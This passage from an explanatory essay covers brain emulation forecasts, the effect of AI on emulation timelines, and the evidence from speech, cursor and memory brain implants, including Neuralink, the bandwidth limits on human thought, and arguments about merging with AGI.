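About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. But they didn't agree on how much detail a scan would need, and 46% said that reading a memory would also require measuring changing activity. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) similarly found that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is missing. One puzzling finding is that some of the tiny spines where synapses sit disappear in cold tissue, then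 grow back in the same places when it warms up, so something else must store their locations.

Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory researchers replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced this problem. One author works for a foundation that supports brain preservation. The memory researchers were less optimistic, with a median of 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

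*How likely is brain preservation to work*, a post by one of the survey's authors, explains that they ran the survey because the public had little reason to trust any one person's estimate. The survey shows that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously and many others doubt it, but it can't show who is right. Nobody has ever read a detailed memory from a preserved brain, so the respondents could not have learned from experience how accurate their guesses are.

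They also guessed when someone would first emulate each of three species. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, they gave a 10% chance by 2075 and 90% by 2200.

Schons is more optimistic. He thinks that, with enough funding, a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But the costs could easily be ten times higher, he adds, and the human date 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a timeline of a few decades. Schons's forecast differs from the survey's partly because the survey was about an emulation that behaves just like the particular brain it came from, while Schons is forecasting a generic human one.

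### Would advanced AI shorten the timetable?

In 2023 proofreading made up most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain, and two years later an AI system called PATHFINDER had made it far faster. More capable systems could design better microscopes and gels, write the simulation software, and work out how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. The survey's respondents answered before AI systems could do much research on their own, so the dates they gave may be too late.

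Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole project. Brain emulation has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many involve handling tissue. Those steps can go only as fast as the chemistry allows, and people need years of practice to learn them. A new discovery could also add work, for instance if modelling a neuron accurately turned out to require hundreds of different proteins.

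Suppose, for illustration, that the project would take 30 years, 18 for analysis and programming and 12 for laboratory work. If AI did the analysis and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take a little over 12 years.

AI could also speed up the laboratory work by running more robots and microscopes at once. Twelve times as many microscopes would cut a year of imaging to a month. But expanding and imaging a piece of tissue takes four or five days however many machines there are, and neurons grown for experiments need months to mature. Testing whether an emulated mouse remembers things as a real one does after six months also requires waiting six months for the real mouse.

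I think very capable AI would probably make human emulation possible decades before the survey's median date. It's much less likely to reduce the work to weeks, partly because mistakes would be irreversible. If technicians sliced up Ruth's brain and then discovered that they should have stained one more protein, they couldn't start again. A careful team would finish its tests on mice, and perhaps monkeys, before cutting into a person's brain. As long as someone kept paying for the cooling, Ruth's brain could be stored at −135°C until those tests were done.

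## Trials of brain implants and the prospect of merging with AGI

Some people hope to keep up with AGI by joining their living brains to it, which wouldn't require slicing up a brain. They use the word "merging" for three things. The first is using AI through the eyes, ears and fingers, as anyone who asks a chatbot for help already does. The second is linking the brain to an AI through implanted electrodes, bypassing the senses. The third is replacing brain tissue with faster hardware, as in Chalmers's thought experiment about silicon chips. Researchers are testing implants in small numbers of patients, but nobody knows how to replace the tissue people think with.

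### Why people want to merge

Deutsch thinks an AGI could never permanently surpass people, because they could give themselves any extra speed or memory it had. He told Patel that people could do this with the same technology that made the faster computer possible. In his view, merging with machines began with writing.

Patel doubted that speed and memory would be easy to add to a brain. Writing is a good precedent for adding memory, since a library holds far more than anyone could remember. But writing hasn't made anyone's neurons faster, and people still read about four words a second. People could certainly use a faster computer, but its thinking wouldn't necessarily be theirs, just as hiring a quick accountant doesn't make someone quick at arithmetic.

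In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny devices in the brain will link the neocortex to computers in the cloud. Our ancestors gained language and art when they evolved more neocortex, and he thinks adding artificial layers will bring abilities just as new. He expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has a more defensive motive. He worries that AI will leave people behind because the link between people and computers is slow. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that dealing with people would be like talking to a tree for a fast AI, since a person's output averages less than one bit a second over a whole day.

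Noland Arbaugh was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. It reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement and uses them to move a cursor. The journalist Ashlee Vance, who covered Arbaugh, wrote in *The Merge* that he would have AI "fused right into his brain", but if Arbaugh asks a chatbot a question, he reads the answer on a screen like everyone else.

### Reading speech from the brain

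The most advanced implants help people who can no longer speak clearly. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the cortex that moves the lips, tongue and jaw. When the patient tries to talk, a program guesses the intended speech sounds from the activity of nearby neurons. A language model then turns the likely sounds into likely words.

In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues described the first such system with a large vocabulary, in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. Their participant had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She could use any of 125,000 words and communicated at 62 words a minute, but almost one word in four was wrong.

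*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant that cut errors in decoding speech to one word in forty for a man with ALS. In a five-hour operation, surgeons opened a five-centimetre square of his skull and inserted four chips, each about three millimetres across, with 256 electrodes in all. In the first session, after half an hour of training, the system got over 99% of his words right from a vocabulary of 50. He cried with joy when the words appeared, and the researchers paused the test so that he and his family could celebrate.

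*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed the same man for nearly two years. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Without the implant, he communicated at six or seven words a minute, either with a head-controlled mouse or through people who had learned to understand his speech.

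A different 2023 system, which *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) includes in its comparison, records from the surface of the brain. These are the results when researchers told participants what to say:

| Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with ALS, 2023 | 128 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
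| Woman after a stroke, 2023 (surface) | 253 | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Man with ALS, 2024 | 256 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Same man, speaking aloud, 2026 | 256 | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Same man, mouthing silently, 2026 | 256 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The man was most accurate when he tried to speak aloud, but he found silent mouthing much faster and less tiring. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated about 8% as wrong. The rest were mostly right.

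Speech implants rely heavily on a language model to correct the decoder's errors. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday (2026) trained a decoder without one on recordings from a person with ALS, and it got 23.8% of characters wrong. If errors were independent, a five-letter word would be fully correct only about a quarter of the time. A language model can repair most of these errors, but it can also turn a bad guess into a fluent sentence. The man with ALS rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct".

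Producing sound directly is harder. In 2025 researchers synthesised the same man's voice from his brain activity almost instantly. Listeners choosing from six sentences picked the right one 94% of the time. When they wrote down what they heard, they typically got 44% of the words wrong.

Other patients type by attempting finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed this way where they live. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The system needed as few as 30 sentences to learn a user's signals.

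### Neuralink and its competitors

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits a second in his first research session and later at 8.0. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* quotes the company's admission that some threads had pulled out of his brain within weeks, leaving fewer working electrodes and slower control. Neuralink then rewrote the software, which made Arbaugh faster than he had been before the threads pulled out.

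Neuralink took measures against retraction before operating on its second participant. According to the company's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, he moved a cursor within five minutes of first connecting the device to his computer. By early 2026 there were 21 participants, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an article on the fan site Tesla North. One of them controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits a second in his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for people using an ordinary mouse.

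In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink start a trial that could support an application to sell its brain implant, which is still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies. Most of the performance figures come from Neuralink itself. PYMNTS (2025) reported that the company had submitted a paper on its first three patients to a medical journal.

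*From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) compares the different compromises that Neuralink's rivals have made. Synchron threads its electrodes into a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker and less precise signal. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface. It has tested the film in five people who were already having brain surgery, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*.

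Paradromics uses electrodes that penetrate the cortex. In September 2026, it announced that its first long-term user had talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Her device is fully implanted, while the man in Card and colleagues' trial has sockets on his skull, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect him to a cart of computers.

### Writing to the brain

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that all these speech implants only carry information out of the brain. Merging with an AGI in Kurzweil's sense would also require getting information into it.

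The most successful device for this is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. It has about 20 electrodes and turns sound into pulses on the auditory nerve. It works well partly because the brain can already use signals from that nerve.

Researchers have also stimulated the cortex itself. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm. Sensors in the arm's hand controlled pulses to the part of his cortex that handles touch. With this feedback, his typical time to pick up an object and move it fell from 21 seconds to 10. The same year, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues placed 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex. She saw spots of light and could recognise some letters formed by the spots.

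These devices write simple sensations. A memory prosthesis comes closer to writing thoughts, because it stimulates the hippocampus, a structure the brain needs for forming new memories. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in 2018 on eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures. It worked like this:

1. Each patient saw a picture and, after a delay, tried to pick it out from several others.
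2. The researchers recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1.
3. They built a model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's when the patient was forming a memory successfully.
4. While the patient looked at new pictures, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model produced.

Stimulation improved short-term memory in the task by about 37%, and memory over a longer delay by about 35%.

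In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues looked for a pattern of firing that went with each category of picture, such as animals or tools, in 14 patients. They then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern. Memory changed significantly in only 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. Among patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

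That is promising for treating memory loss, but the patients still had to look at the pictures. The device helped them store what they saw, and nobody used it to insert a fact they hadn't learned. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, describe five possible levels of brain interface, from simple commands up to two-way "cognitive exchange". Several of them work at a company called Uploading Inc, and even they treat this exchange as the final stage of development.

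### The bandwidth problem

Musk's argument assumes that people have far more to tell a computer than they can convey with their fingers or voices. We can test this by comparing information rates in bits per second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At 56 words a minute, with about six characters to a word including the space, the man with ALS was producing about 5.6 characters a second, or 5.6 bits. Here is how that compares with other rates:

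| Channel | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Typing with an implant, 22 words a minute | 2 |
| Speech implant, 56 words a minute | 6 |
| Fast cursor control with Neuralink | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation, 160 words a minute | 16 |
| Raw signals from the man's 256 electrodes | 120 million |
| Light-sensing cone cells in one eye | 1.6 billion |
| Fast network cable | 10 billion |

His electrodes already deliver about twenty million times more data than the resulting words contain. Most of it is noise, repetition, or signals unrelated to what he wants to say.

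Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour is limited to about 10 bits a second. A very good typist presses ten keys a second, which at one bit a key gives 10 bits a second. Their evidence also includes tasks that hardly depend on the fingers. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of 52! orders, so its order contains log₂(52!), or about 226 bits. One memory champion learned a pack in under 13 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. The champion only had to look at the cards, so slow hands can't explain the limit.

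At 10 bits a second, a person who lived to 100 and never slept would take in or put out about 4 gigabytes. The network cable listed in the table could send that in about three seconds.

The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. In typing, this includes which key a person presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the brain also controls the body quickly and mostly without our noticing. Someone who slips on ice and recovers adjusts dozens of muscles in a fraction of a second, and a count of deliberate choices omits those adjustments.

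The number is also uncertain. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits a second. They assumed that listeners predict each syllable only from the one before it, so their figure is higher than it would be for a listener who follows the whole conversation.

Bits don't measure effort or importance. A chess player can think for half an hour and then choose one of 32 moves. That choice is only five bits, even though the brain may have done an enormous amount of work to make it.

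These objections show that the brain does much more than 10 bits' worth of processing a second. They offer little support for Musk's proposal, because he doesn't want to send processing such as balancing on ice to an AI. His proposal depends on people having many finished thoughts that they can't express fast enough. He has suggested that people could send ideas without compressing them into words, but an idea may contain less than it seems to. For example, someone who vividly imagines a tiger usually can't count its stripes. Zheng and Meister joke that for language, a Neuralink with a vast number of electrodes might end up about as fast as a phone call.

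Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives a rate of over 200 bits a second for the company's device. The company tested it by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. This is a good test of the electrodes, but it doesn't measure how fast someone could communicate through the device, because the sheep were only listening.

### Surgery, scarring and memory the brain can use

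Implants also face biological obstacles that faster electronics wouldn't remove. The brain moves slightly inside the skull, and its glial cells form scar tissue around hard implants, both of which can weaken the signal. The results from the man with ALS are encouraging, because over 90% of the electrodes on each chip could still detect neurons firing after 19 months. The pattern of activity when he spoke changed slowly, and the software kept adjusting to it in the background.

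But someone who receives an implant at 30 might want it to work for 50 years. Suppose each device lasts ten years and each operation has a 2% chance of a serious complication. Five operations would then carry a nearly 10% chance of at least one serious complication. A person might need surgery even more often to keep up with improvements in AI hardware.

Nobody knows how to write a concept into the cortex either. Khajehnejad and colleagues explain that the brain's signals for moving the mouth are fairly concentrated, while word meanings involve much wider networks. This is partly why small chips can read attempted speech so well. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so an implant with 1,024 electrodes has one electrode for roughly every 16 million neurons. Neurons are also connected differently in each person, so a pattern that reminds one person of their grandmother would probably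 mean nothing in another person's brain.

Adding memory to the brain runs into the same problem. A laptop can use a new memory chip because the chip stores data in a standard format and the laptop can retrieve any item by its address. The brain has no known equivalent of those addresses. It retrieves memories by association, so a smell can bring back a memory of a holiday. To be useful in this way, an artificial memory would have to respond to the smell with a pattern that the rest of the brain could use, and keep doing so as the brain's own connections changed.

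A phone avoids all this by presenting information as words and pictures, which the brain can already interpret. This makes looking things up slower than remembering them, but it works for everyone and needs no surgery.

### Whether the person would still contribute

Suppose engineers solve these problems and link someone to an AGI that thinks a thousand times faster. A project takes 100 hours, and one of those hours needs the person's own judgement. The AGI does the other 99 hours of work in about six minutes, so the whole project takes about 66 minutes, 60 of which are the person's. However fast the AGI gets, the pair can never be more than 100 times faster than before, while a competitor who leaves the person out has no such limit.

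Leaving people out might not make the work worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do better than either partner when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. These results may not carry over to an implant, because the AI systems were older and people used them through screens, but a faster connection wouldn't help someone who overrules good advice.

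Speech implants already raise a small version of this problem. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that when a system decodes meanings rather than movements, the language model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain. As the model gets better at completing sentences, it becomes harder to tell how much of a sentence came from the user.

If people contributed only goals to a merger with AGI, they would gain little from an implant, because anyone can already choose a goal with a keyboard. The choice could still be important even if people make it slowly. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 plans, and that choice can matter more than all the fast work that follows from it. But people have to understand the plans to choose well.

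Deutsch would reply that the person could be sped up too. Brains take about a fifth of a second over each conscious step, and neurons can't fire a thousand times faster than they do. A link between brain and computer therefore wouldn't be enough. To think at an AGI's speed, people would have to move much of their thinking onto other hardware that replaces or copies what their neurons do.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks merging with AI could amount to suicide. In *Artificial You* (2019), she raises the possibility that chips can't support consciousness. Even if they can, she argues, the person might not survive. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information that persists as the matter in the body changes. But radical enhancement deliberately changes the pattern, so anyone who holds his view must say how much change a person can survive. Schneider thinks nobody has a principled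 answer.

A defender of merging can point out that ordinary life changes the pattern too. A woman of 50 has very different memories, skills and opinions from the girl she was at five, and we still say she survived. Parfit would add that survival can come in degrees, so there may be no exact line between surviving and not surviving. These replies make small additions look safe, especially ones a person can switch off. They are less reassuring about a millionfold expansion, because the original person's memories and habits might be a tiny part of the result, and that person might then have survived only slightly.

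### What trials in patients can tell healthy people

Some results from the trials would also apply to healthy people. Healthy brains scar and move too, so the trials are good evidence about how long electrodes last and how often surgery goes wrong. They also show that a person can work with an implant for most of the day, for months.

The benefits don't carry over as easily to healthy people. For the man with ALS, 56 words a minute was eight or nine times faster than any other way he had to communicate. A healthy person who talks at 160 words a minute would slow to about a third of their normal speed. The man with ALS also had strong reasons to accept the risk of brain surgery, which researchers would find much harder to justify for a healthy person who wanted to send emails faster.

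Even for patients, an implant isn't always the fastest option. The man with ALS also had an eye tracker, which required no surgery, and Card and colleagues compared it with his brain-controlled cursor. The cursor was much faster for small targets on the screen, at 2.9 bits a second against 0.8, but the eye tracker was faster for larger ones, at 2.6 against 1.7.

The speech and cursor implants read signals from attempts to move. Healthy people can already act on those signals with their muscles, so reading them with electrodes might save a little time but wouldn't give them new ideas. The memory trials are more relevant to enhancement. But the patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and stimulation seemed to help most when memory was already poor, so a healthy hippocampus may have less room to improve.

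Nobody has run the trial needed to find out whether implants enhance healthy people. It would have to compare volunteers who had an implant with equally well-trained volunteers who used a keyboard and the same AI.
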